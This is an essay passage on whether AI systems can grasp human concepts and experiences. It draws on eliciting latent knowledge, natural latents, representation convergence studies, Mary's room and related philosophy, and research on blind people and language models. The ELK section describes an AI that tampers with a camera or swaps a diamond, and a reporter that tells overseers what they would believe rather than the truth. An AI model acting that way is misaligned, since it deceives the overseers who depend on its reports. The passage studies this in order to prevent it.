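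A more ordinary case is a woman who runs her late mother's bakery and wants her mother to be proud of her. She believes her mother is watching. An AI adviser whose model contains no afterlife could handle this wish in several ways. It could ignore the wish and advise her to sell the bakery. It could produce a message in her mother's voice, which might make her feel that her mother was proud, but that feeling isn't what she wanted. It could ask what her mother would have thought, or help her live up to the standards her mother taught her. These last two can conflict, for instance if her mother taught her to take risks but would have hated a second shop.

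More data about the bakery or the afterlife would not settle which reading is right. People have practice at carrying values over after a belief changes, since many who lose a religious belief still tend graves and keep promises to the dead. An AI could learn how the woman would want to carry her wish over, which seems better than imposing a general rule. But people who lose the same belief do different things with the values that depended on it, and she still holds hers, so she may have no view yet about what should replace it.

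### Getting a system to report what it knows

Even when a concept matches something real, a system may not report on it truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the AI picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not forecast the video correctly. The goal is therefore to train a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

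People can only supply training answers for cases they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and outputs its location. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when something has happened that a person would miss, which is when the answer matters most. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does.

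The same problem could arise in a hospital where doctors train the guardian to say whether silent patients are in pain, using cases the doctors are sure about. The guardian may later model a patient's nervous system well enough to detect pain that leaves no visible sign. If training has produced a human simulator, the guardian will still answer "no" for such a patient, because that is what a doctor would conclude from the chart.

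The guardian in this example understands the question. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the system could have known better, and one sign that it could have is that it can predict how people would use the words. The obstacle is that training rewards the system for agreeing with people.

Greater capability can make this worse. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, a translator can find the diamond by checking the points inside the vault. If the predictor represents molecules or fields instead, the translator needs a longer rule. The human simulator only has to model a person, and people do not become more complicated as the predictor grows. A training method that favours simple solutions could therefore produce a translator for a small predictor and a simulator for a large one. A stronger AI will also come up with more plans that people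 cannot understand, so more of its behaviour will fall outside the cases they can label.

AI assistants could teach people to label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this teaching would keep up with what the AI learns. Training a network to predict how a protein folds may be much easier than training one that can also explain why, and the same may be true of other knowledge. In the worst case, the most accurate model has no component for "diamond," and a person who adopted it would no longer know how to ask about diamonds.

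They found penalising computation more promising than the other approaches. The predictor has already worked out what happened, and a direct translator can reuse that work, whereas a human simulator has to reason from the video again. The penalty might therefore favour honesty, although they also describe cases in which it would not. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe.

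Christiano and colleagues reject any training method for which they can imagine a plausible failure, so they have not shown that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They also say they don't know whether mismatched concepts make up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Whether different minds find the same concepts

The translation might be easy if capable minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out most of the things a word could mean. According to the *natural abstraction* hypothesis, the world favours certain concepts, and a wide range of minds will find them.

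Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this. They ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her concept is a function of whatever concepts another agent, Bob, uses. Take two well-separated portions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Temperature is a *natural latent* of the two because it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** once you know the temperature, the details of one portion tell you nothing more about the other.
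- **Redundancy:** either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Bob can use any concepts he likes, as long as he makes the same predictions as Alice about the two portions and his concepts account for everything the portions have in common. The portions have temperature in common, because it can be recovered from either one, so Bob's concepts must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents are guaranteed to be contained in Bob's concepts. Bob could use a complete description of the first portion as his concept, so Alice's concept has to be recoverable from that portion alone. He could also use a complete description of the second, so her concept has to be recoverable from that one alone too.

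The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch nearly always does so in the second, and seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's winner.

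But natural latents do not always exist, and the driver's concept of a burden doesn't look like one, because no single part of his daughter's life would reveal all of it. Her calendar would show the hours she spends on him but not her shame, and her bank statements would show neither. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions. A far more capable agent will predict many things better than a person can, and the guarantee does not cover those.

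Two agents may share a concept even if nothing guarantees that they will. A language model has to learn how people use the word "burden" to predict what they write, whether or not the physical world makes that concept a natural one to learn. This is a good reason to expect capable models to know human concepts. It is less clear that a model will connect those concepts to everything else it knows, as a direct translator would.

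### What comparisons of networks have found

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One test uses a set of captioned photographs. It compares each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model's representations with its caption's ten nearest in a language model's, and counts how many match. With 1,000 photographs, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance (10/999).

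Another measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the whole pattern of similarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score two unrelated networks get by chance rises with the number of dimensions used to represent each item. When there are as many dimensions as items, that score can be about 0.5 out of 1. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well.

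Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that photographs no longer went with their captions, and measuring how high the scores went by chance. After this correction, the evidence that networks converge on the same overall structure largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. *From Plato to Aristotle*, by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), responded in October that correcting for the best match between layers can itself remove the trend, so overall convergence remains an open question.

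If these findings extend to concepts like the driver's, a guardian might agree with him that being washed by a daughter is like being fed by her, but misjudge how much worse he would find being washed. Even this may overstate how well the guardian would understand him, because two sets of concepts can have similar structure but different content, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues.

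Comparisons between networks and brains are harder to interpret. Researchers have looked for the same convergence between networks and biological vision, but Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that the choice of measure can change which models seem most like the brain. They also cite a warning that models with many dimensions can fit brain recordings well without working as a brain does. Even a match in vision would be weak evidence that networks and people share concepts such as friendship or fairness.

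Concepts that agree on ordinary cases can also diverge on inputs produced by an attacker or by optimisation. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of an image classifier that recognises apples as people do, but labels a picture of one a toaster after someone adds barely perceptible noise. Even without an attacker, an image optimised to be as apple-like as possible for the classifier departs from the human concept. Training on several resolutions at once brings the classifier's concepts much closer to human ones, so better methods can narrow the gap. But a more capable agent searches through more options, so it is more likely to find ones where its concepts differ from a person's.

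In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a first step. He thinks they show what information matters at a distance, but much less about how to represent it or what laws connect the resulting variables. He considers the question of how networks represent their surroundings "wide open". One reader objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes work on natural latents for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely dealing with friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a set of test cases that includes monogamy and consciousness, but leaves the mathematics for later. So far the theory is clearest about physical quantities, which people seldom value for their own sake.

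### If ants had aligned humans

A comment on that post proposes "honesty" as another test case and mentions ant traps, which lead ants to carry poison home as food. Someone who sets a trap deceives the ants, but we would hardly call that person dishonest, probably because we don't see ourselves as communicating with ants. The commenter worries that a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with us the same way.

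In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests. He assumes the humans do what they were aligned to do, and asks what success would look like in terms of the ants' own concepts.

Ants might want bridges and protection from anteaters, but humans who provided only these would let a disease destroy the colonies. Humans whose goal was the satisfaction of killing anteaters might breed anteaters and release them next to the nests to have more to kill. If the ants allowed only actions they could recognise, humans could lead an infected ant away from the colony but could not develop an antifungal drug. If humans could do anything except alter the anthill, they might fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, without learning whether the ants would have accepted slightly different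 anthills in order to live on other planets.

In Conitzer's last scenario, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that could understand the offer would have to be different from actual ants. The same doubt applies to proposals that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more. A far more capable agent will have options that nobody has conceived of and that don't fit human concepts well, so people's existing preferences may not rank them.

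One reply is that people, unlike ants, can extend their concepts when they meet new cases. Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near a limit. But he points out that the reply holds only if nothing important is permanently beyond human understanding, and he sees no basis for confidence about that. He notes that people still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

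The comparison with ants is weaker than it looks, because people can often judge an option they don't understand if someone truthfully describes its effects in their terms. Patients agree to MRI scans without understanding the physics, for example, because a doctor can tell them what the scan is for and what the risks are. Nobody can explain an option to an ant this way, so humans are in a much better position than ants, provided that the AI describes the effects honestly and that those effects can be described in human terms.

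People have to revise their terms when the effects don't fit them. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how concepts split, merge and change their boundaries as explanations improve. For example, before ventilators, a person's heart, breathing and brain stopped within minutes of one another, so there was little need to decide which one determined death. Ventilators then kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee proposed treating such patients as dead. Many countries now do, but New Jersey exempts people whose religious beliefs reject this definition.

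People did extend the concept, which is consistent with the reply. But the concept they held in 1940 did not settle the question, and different groups answered it differently when they had to decide. A very capable AI in 1940 might have forecast each group's answer, but it could not have found that answer among the group's existing preferences.

The driver could face such a choice if an implant could restore his speech and understanding after the stroke, partly by predicting his words from twelve years of his messages. When he said "no machines", he was talking about a machine to filter his blood. He never had a reason to ask whether sentences produced by an implant would be his own, or whether he would count this as recovery. Nobody can ask him now without first fitting the implant, and then his answer would come partly from the implant.

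## Whether an experience can be known from the outside

A guardian could share all the driver's concepts and still lack phenomenal knowledge. It might learn exactly what he meant by "tired" from twelve years of messages, and predict from his blood tests how tired he would say he was after each dialysis session, without knowing what that tiredness is like. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could work out what an experience is like from facts about a body and its behaviour. Their examples have mostly been bats, Martians and a scientist who has never seen colour, but their arguments also apply to an AI that has to understand people without being one.

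### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to be a Bat?*, chose bats because nearly everyone believes they have experiences, yet they perceive the world mainly by sonar, which resembles no human sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature.
2. Facts about what its experience is like belong to a particular point of view, and only someone similar enough to take up that point of view can fully understand them.
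3. Physical facts do not belong to any one point of view. A Martian who cannot see could still understand what lightning is.
4. Science describes physical things better by leaving particular points of view behind. Doing the same with an experience leaves out the very thing we wanted to know.
5. So a physical description of a bat, however complete, does not tell us what it is like to be one.

Imagining another being's life isn't enough to know how that being experiences it. A person can picture having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but Nagel points out that this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Similarly, a healthy doctor who imagines spending three days a week on dialysis may learn only how a healthy doctor would feel about it, and mistake that for how a patient feels.

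Nagel thought that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that everything including the mind is physical, could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. He also thought that one person can know what another's experience is like, because a point of view is a type that many individuals can share rather than being private to one. This gets harder as the two become less alike. People understand one another only partly, and Nagel allowed that someone who knew what it was like to find obstacles by tapping a cane might form a rough idea of what a bat's sonar is like.

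An AI that studies people is in much the same position as Nagel's Martians, who might learn more about the human brain than we ever will. He says they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. If he is right, more data about brains would not be enough by itself to show what human experience is like. He also proposed an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that creatures incapable of having them could understand. It would probably work best for the structure of experience. For example, one can tell a person blind from birth that orange lies between red and yellow, and that nothing looks reddish green. Nagel expected this method to reach "a blank wall eventually", but only after going well beyond what anyone can express now. A very capable AI might take it much further than people have.

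How much this would achieve depends on whether phenomenal knowledge can be approximate. Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that it can, and compares three experts on colour. One has normal sight, one sees only in shades of grey, and one has no eyes. The expert who sees only grey can know that seeing scarlet is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet, and so arguably has a better grasp of what seeing scarlet is like than the expert without eyes. An AI with no experiences would be in a worse position than the expert without eyes, who at least knows what it is like to hear and touch things.

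### Mary and the missing colour

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, put the problem in a form that doesn't depend on how similar two creatures are. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision, including which wavelengths reach the eye and how the brain then produces the sentence "The sky is blue." Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thinks it obvious that she learns something. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that some information is not physical.

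In a survey cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, 82% of respondents shared his intuition that Mary, while still in the room, would not know what it is like to see red.

Jackson thought that Nagel had made the problem look like a weakness of human imagination. Physicalism is not a claim about what people can imagine, but if it were true, Mary would not need to imagine what seeing color is like, because the facts she had learned would already include it. If Nagel is right, an AI might overcome the obstacle by becoming more like us. But if Jackson was right in 1982, an AI could not work out what an experience is like from physical facts alone, however well it reasoned, because Mary would still not know however clever she was.

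Having experiences would not be enough either. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who moves from a black-and-white room to one with abstract paintings and coloured furniture, but nothing whose colour she has read about. She now knows what it is like to see blue, but she may wrongly think that the sky looks to other people the way a red chair looks to her. She has to see the sky to find out. Similarly, an AI that felt something would still have to work out which of its feelings, if any, resembled the driver's.

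### What Mary gains

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, accepts that no lesson could teach someone what Vegemite tastes like, but denies that tasting it provides any information. He holds, crediting the view to Laurence Nemirow, that the taster instead gains the ability to recognise the taste, imagine it, and use the imagined taste to predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, defends the same view at greater length and adds the ability to remember the experience.

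Lewis illustrated this with a machine. One part stores information and reasons with it, and another makes a template of each pattern it encounters to recognise it later. Giving the machine a full description of a pattern it has never encountered doesn't create a template. According to Lewis, the machine then lacks an ability rather than information, or at most lacks the information in a usable form.

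If he is right, a guardian could know every fact about dialysis, including every fact about how it feels, and lack only a skill. It might not need the skill, because it could calculate what a person has to imagine. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can predict whether they would want more by imagining the taste, and a good enough model of their brain would produce the same prediction.

Critics doubt that the abilities and the knowledge are the same thing. Earl Conee described a person who cannot imagine colours at all but surely knows what green looks like while staring at something green, which suggests that someone can have the knowledge without the ability to imagine. He also described Martha, who is so good at visualising intermediate shades that she could imagine cherry red if she tried, but who doesn't know what it looks like until she tries. Her case suggests that someone can have the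 ability without the knowledge.

A more popular reply among physicalists is that Mary gains a new concept, through which she grasps a fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He may know that John is in Amsterdam but have forgotten that he is John. When he remembers, he gains knowledge without learning any new fact about where people are. This reply lets physicalists accept David Papineau's point that Mary does seem to lack some concepts of colour experience before she leaves the room.

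An AI in Mary's position would have all the facts about the driver but lack one way of thinking about them, and this can lead to the wrong action. A nurse may know that patient 4017 is allergic to penicillin and still give it to the man in front of her because she doesn't realise he is patient 4017. A wristband would prevent the mistake. Similarly, an AI could connect its physical descriptions to people's words for their experiences, and so identify which pattern of nerve activity the driver would call unbearable. Whether this would be enough depends on what someone learns from feeling pain that they could not learn from the word.

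### Whether Mary would learn anything

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He thought people underestimate how much she would know if she really had all the physical facts. If her captors tried to fool her with a blue banana, she would notice, because she would know how her own nervous system responds to blue and to yellow.

Dennett later described RoboMary, a robot whose colour vision is locked so that she sees only in grey. As Alter recounts in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, RoboMary looks at a ripe tomato and records the state her mind enters. She uses a model of herself to calculate the state she would have entered if her colour vision had been working, then adjusts herself to enter that state. Now she knows what it is like to see a red tomato, although she has never seen one in colour.

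Alter objects that RoboMary used her knowledge to change herself instead of deducing what red looks like. Someone might similarly learn what the angles of a trapezoid add up to by using a device that rearranges their brain, without working through a proof. Alter therefore thinks the case doesn't undermine Jackson's argument. *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* makes a different objection.

The difference between deduction and self-modification matters less for a guardian than for physicalism, because the patient would be equally well served either way. Alter accepts that RoboMary ends up knowing what red looks like, and that people could gain such knowledge without the experience. But RoboMary was working out a state of her own mind, and she already had the parts that produce it. The guardian may lack that advantage, because an AI built very differently from the driver might have no state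 that corresponds to his exhaustion and would have to build one.

Akins (1993) thought Nagel had given up on the science too early. In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, she used research on bats' brains to argue that a bat may not have a point of view at all, and that objective study brings us closer to a creature's experience instead of further away. Many questions that seem to be about a bat's inner life depend on unanswered questions about what parts of its brain do. Even simple facts can help, as when Dennett noted that a bat's sonar reaches only a few metres, so whatever its sonar experience is like, it includes no distant view.

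Daniel Stoljar makes a similar point about Mary. Nobody has the complete physical knowledge she is supposed to have, so our confidence about what she could not deduce from it may only reflect our ignorance. These replies are the most encouraging for anyone who expects greater capability to help, because an AI could do the missing science. But they show only that the question is open. Someone who agrees with Nagel can reply that even after scientists have explained what every part of a bat's brain does, we may still not know what it is like to be a bat.

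Jackson later changed his mind. In 1982 he had held that *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, have no effect on the physical world. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that Mary's new knowledge must have purely physical causes, such as light reaching her eyes and leaving a trace in her memory, so she has no good reason to believe that what she has learned goes beyond the physical. He came to think that someone who knew enough physical facts could in principle deduce what red looks like. He suggests that Mary seems to learn a new kind of fact because the senses deliver complicated information about relations so quickly that it seems to be about something simple. He adds that experience was never the only possible source of this knowledge, because a false memory of seeing red would also provide it.

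Other philosophers, including Alter, still defend the original argument. If the later Jackson is right, a more capable AI could eventually gain phenomenal knowledge by deduction, but he doesn't say how to make the deduction, and nobody has made it. RoboMary does have a method, which is to change herself.

### What a perfect predictor could get wrong

In 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who could predict everything people would do and say at a ceremony for the war dead, but who felt no compassion or reverence. Suppose the guardian could likewise predict everything patients would report and choose, and every change in their pulse. Anything it still didn't know about their experience would matter in practice only if knowing it would lead to a different decision.

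Often the guardian would not need to share a patient's experience to act on it. If it knows that the patient would scream during a procedure, beg for it to stop and afterwards call it the worst hour of their life, it has ample reason to order pain relief. Vets treat animals whose senses they do not share, with much less evidence.

The guardian could still be wrong about whether a patient feels anything. One mixture of surgical drugs might remove pain, while another only paralyses the patient, steadies the pulse and prevents any memory of the operation. The guardian would predict the same stillness and lack of complaint for both. To tell them apart, it would need a theory of which brain states people feel. A more capable AI could develop a better theory by studying patients who can report what they feel, but it could not check the theory directly on patients who cannot.

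Someone who has felt pain can still fail to recognize it in others. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do.

The philosopher Tim Mulgan nevertheless claims, in the Oxford University Press article *What might superintelligences value?*, that superintelligent machines could reliably benefit us only if they understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals, experiences, achievements and relationships that can go well or badly. He doesn't argue for this in the article, but the word "reliably" suggests a reason. A machine that understands distress might recognise it in a situation nobody has faced before, while records cover only what people have found distressing so far.

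A perfect predictor would not have this weakness, because it could also forecast what people would say about new situations. Mulgan's worry is more serious for real systems, which predict imperfectly. Digital twins already do worse when circumstances change. But people who know an experience from the inside make errors too. They often project their own feelings onto others, as surrogates seem to do when they recommend treatment for relatives with dementia. Mulgan's list also covers more than sensation, and a system that pursues goals may understand a good deal about having one thwarted, whether or not it feels anything.

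In online discussions of AI, Mitchell Porter has argued more narrowly that an AI that believes only in computation and physical things could form a concept such as "whatever causes people to talk about pain", but would not spontaneously attach the right significance to it. The claim could mean either that the AI would not know that pain is bad, or that it would know and not care. Whether knowing this would motivate an AI is a separate question.

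An AI could probably learn that pain is bad the way people learn that a poison is deadly without taking it. *Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that knowledge of facts, as philosophers have traditionally defined it, does not require any experience. This is consistent with Porter's claim that the AI would not attach the significance by itself, since its designers could supply it. He also allows a remote chance that a well-guided AI could solve the problem before people do, by building a detailed model of human thought and studying how a simulated philosopher reasons.

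Even so, the AI would be relying on other people's word. Lee argues in *Metaethical Experientialism* that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad. He invites doubters to press a hand against a hot pan and ask themselves whether the experience is bad. If he is right, people can check claims about the value of pain in a way that an AI without feelings could not. Some philosophers disagree, either because introspection can be mistaken or because the value of a pain depends on its context. But Lee's thesis does not imply that experience is the only way to know that pain is bad. For extreme pain, the testimony is so plentiful and consistent that the AI would lose little by relying on it. It would lose more where people disagree about how bad something is, or where their words do not show how much they feel.

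### Comparing one person with another

When the guardian decides for one person, it only needs to know which options that person prefers and by how much relative to the others, not how much the person feels in absolute terms. Relative preferences aren't enough when a decision helps one person and harms another, as dialysis at home might help the driver and exhaust his daughter.

Suppose that the guardian has worked out a utility, a number for how good each option is, for both of them:

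| | Dialysis at home | Dialysis at a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 6 | 4 |
| Daughter | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 9 | 12 |
| Driver, multiplied by ten | 60 | 40 |
| New total | 63 | 48 |

The clinic is better overall with the first set of numbers, but home is better when the driver's numbers are multiplied by ten. Nothing he does could show which set is right. Suppose having no dialysis has a utility of 2 for him in the first set. He would then be indifferent between the clinic and an even chance of home or no dialysis, because 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is the clinic's utility. He would still be indifferent with the larger numbers, because 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40.

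His mistakes would not show how strongly he feels either. Under the Boltzmann formula, multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β, his reliability, by ten does not change how likely he is to make any choice, including the erratic ones. Asking him would not help, because if he says "eight out of ten", the guardian still has to know whether his eight is the same as his daughter's.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution in work published from the 1950s to the 1970s. It uses *extended preferences*, which are not just between two situations for oneself but between being one person in one situation and a different person in another, with each person's body, history and tastes. For example, someone could ask whether they would rather be the driver at a clinic or his daughter looking after him at home.

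Extended preferences can supply the missing scale. Let k be the number by which the guardian should multiply the driver's utilities before adding them to his daughter's. An observer imagines having an even chance of being the driver or the daughter, and chooses between home and the clinic. Home is worth (6k + 3)/2 and the clinic (4k + 8)/2, so if the observer chooses home, k must be greater than 2.5.

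But the observer has to imagine being the driver as he is, and Nagel thought a dissimilar creature could not fully do this. If she imagines the driver's mornings on the machine with her own dread of needles, she has formed a preference about her life rather than his. An AI cannot avoid the problem by observing people's choices, because nobody gets to choose between being the driver and being his daughter. It could predict what people would say if asked, but their answers would depend on how well they imagined the two lives.

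Harsanyi thought that well-informed observers would have the same extended preferences, because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. John Broome objected that people can accept the same explanation of their preferences and still have different ones. A monk and a banker might agree about how each came to value his own way of life, and each might still prefer his own. If observers disagree in this way, an AI would have to decide whose extended preferences to use, even if it could predict everyone's perfectly.

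Another option is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. This rule allows comparisons between people without requiring anyone to imagine or find out how much each person would feel. As a result, it treats someone choosing between comfort and a runny nose as having as much at stake as someone choosing between comfort and agony.

Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that comparisons between people can be useful without being exact. If the guardian is confident that k is between 0.5 and 2, the clinic is better whatever the exact value, but if k could be anywhere between 1 and 4, the better choice depends on that value. People have similar bodies and brains, so it would be surprising if one person felt everything ten times as strongly as another with no physical difference to explain it.

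A more capable AI could narrow the range if physical facts determine how strongly people feel things, as Lewis and the later Jackson believed. It could compare how far pain disrupts each person's attention, sleep and memory, and how their brains respond to the same injury. Combining these measures into a single scale would still be partly a normative choice. If Jackson was right in 1982, two people could match on all these measures and still differ in how much they hurt, so no measurement could confirm the comparison. The dispute about Mary could therefore change a decision, because the guardian could predict both people perfectly and still choose the wrong option.

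### A knower with no limits

Philosophers of religion have considered the extreme case of a being that knows everything. Linda Zagzebski argues that such a being must be *omnisubjective*, meaning that it perfectly grasps every conscious state of every creature from that creature's first-person perspective. She draws on the case of Mary. If knowing all the facts about seeing red differs from knowing what it is like, then a God who knew only the facts would lack knowledge that any sighted person has, and so would not know everything.

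She suggests perfect empathy as a model. When one person empathises with another, they form something like a copy of the other's feeling while knowing it is a copy. Human copies are partial and often wrong, whereas God's would be complete and exact.

One objection is that omniscience may require only knowledge of every truth. If Lewis is right that knowing what Vegemite tastes like is an ability, a being could know every truth without knowing the taste. Another objection is that some states depend on ignorance or weakness. A patient's fear includes not knowing whether he will survive, and a being that knows the outcome seems unable to share that fear exactly. Zagzebski can reply that the copy represents the patient's uncertainty without making God uncertain, much as a reader can follow a character's fear even when she knows the ending. But critics can answer that such a reader is not afraid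 in the way the character is.

Jackson distinguishes knowing what an experience is like from knowing it as one's own, which even a perfect knower cannot do with someone else's experience. Fred, another of his characters, sees a colour that nobody else can see. Other people might one day learn what it looks like, for example by having his visual system transplanted into them. They would still not know "from the inside" that they were Fred, because they are not. In the same way, the guardian might learn what the driver's pain is like, but only the driver can know it as his own. It is hard to see how lacking that knowledge could lead the guardian to a worse decision.

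Zagzebski argues that God, who by definition has no gaps in knowledge, must grasp every experience. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that is very capable but imperfect. Such an AI might predict people better than they predict one another and still have no grasp of what anything is like for them. Her argument doesn't show that an AI must lack this grasp either, and a guardian would need far less of it than God would. A rough idea of how months of dialysis would feel to the driver might be enough.

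To get a more exact idea of the driver's experience by the method Zagzebski describes, the guardian would have to copy it. RoboMary could do this harmlessly, by putting herself into the state that seeing a tomato leaves behind. But a sufficiently accurate copy of the driver's months of exhaustion and fear might itself be suffering. The guardian would then have caused suffering in order to find out whether it should spare the driver from his.

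## How well people and machines understand experiences they have not had

The Mary's room thought experiment can't be carried out, but researchers can test how much people born blind know about colour, how much healthy people know about illness, and how much a language model knows about bodily sensations. A person or model that lacks an experience usually lacks information about it too, and either could cause mistakes. If more information corrects a mistake without the experience, then missing information was the cause. Lack of experience cannot fully explain a mistake that people who have had the experience also make.

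### What people born blind know about colour

John Locke supposed that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested 20 adults who were born blind and 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The table shows how closely the two groups' piles correlated and how easily sighted people put each feature into words, measured by an index that is higher when they use few words and agree on them.

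| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour. They should have done best on it if they had learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, because colour is the easiest feature to describe. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. For example, blind participants gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such inferences work less well for colour, because related animals often have different colours. When blind participants sorted animals by colour, their piles still partly followed evolutionary relationships, while sighted participants' piles did not.

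Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) replied that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. Speakers tend to leave out what their listeners already know, so they are more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that this can mislead small language models, but that a version of GPT-4 trained only on text correctly gave brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. In earlier work from the same laboratory, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. Since GPT-4 had never seen an animal either, the blind participants' difficulty came from a lack of data.

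Blind people do much better on questions about why things have the colours they do. Like sighted people, they expect two stop signs to be more alike in colour than two cars. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society, says they apply the same reasoning to objects they have never heard of. Even their wrong answers can be sensible. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) reports that some blind participants thought polar bears were black to absorb heat.

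Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 man-made objects were likely to have. Many colours serve a purpose in half of the objects, such as a fairy tale book, but not in the other half, such as an instruction manual. Blind individuals' estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted individuals. Estimates from the text-only GPT-4 correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. Its explanation for its answer about manuals referred to ones it had "seen", so a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to where its answers come from.

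*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) found that blind and sighted people share substantial knowledge of everyday things but differ in the details, most of all about animals. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

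These tests show that blind people can learn a great deal about the role of colour in other people's lives without seeing it, and can use that knowledge in unfamiliar cases. A blind designer, for example, could choose a colour for a warning sign and explain the choice. But blind people have bodies, other senses and a lifetime among sighted people, so their success doesn't guarantee that an AI could do the same for pain or exhaustion. The tests also can't show whether a blind person knows what yellow looks like.

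### Language models and the body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were not directly about the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned movement, such as how much people experience something through actions of the legs.

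The researchers then tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for features not directly about the body, compared with only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4.

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives these correlations with average human ratings:

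| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | about 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

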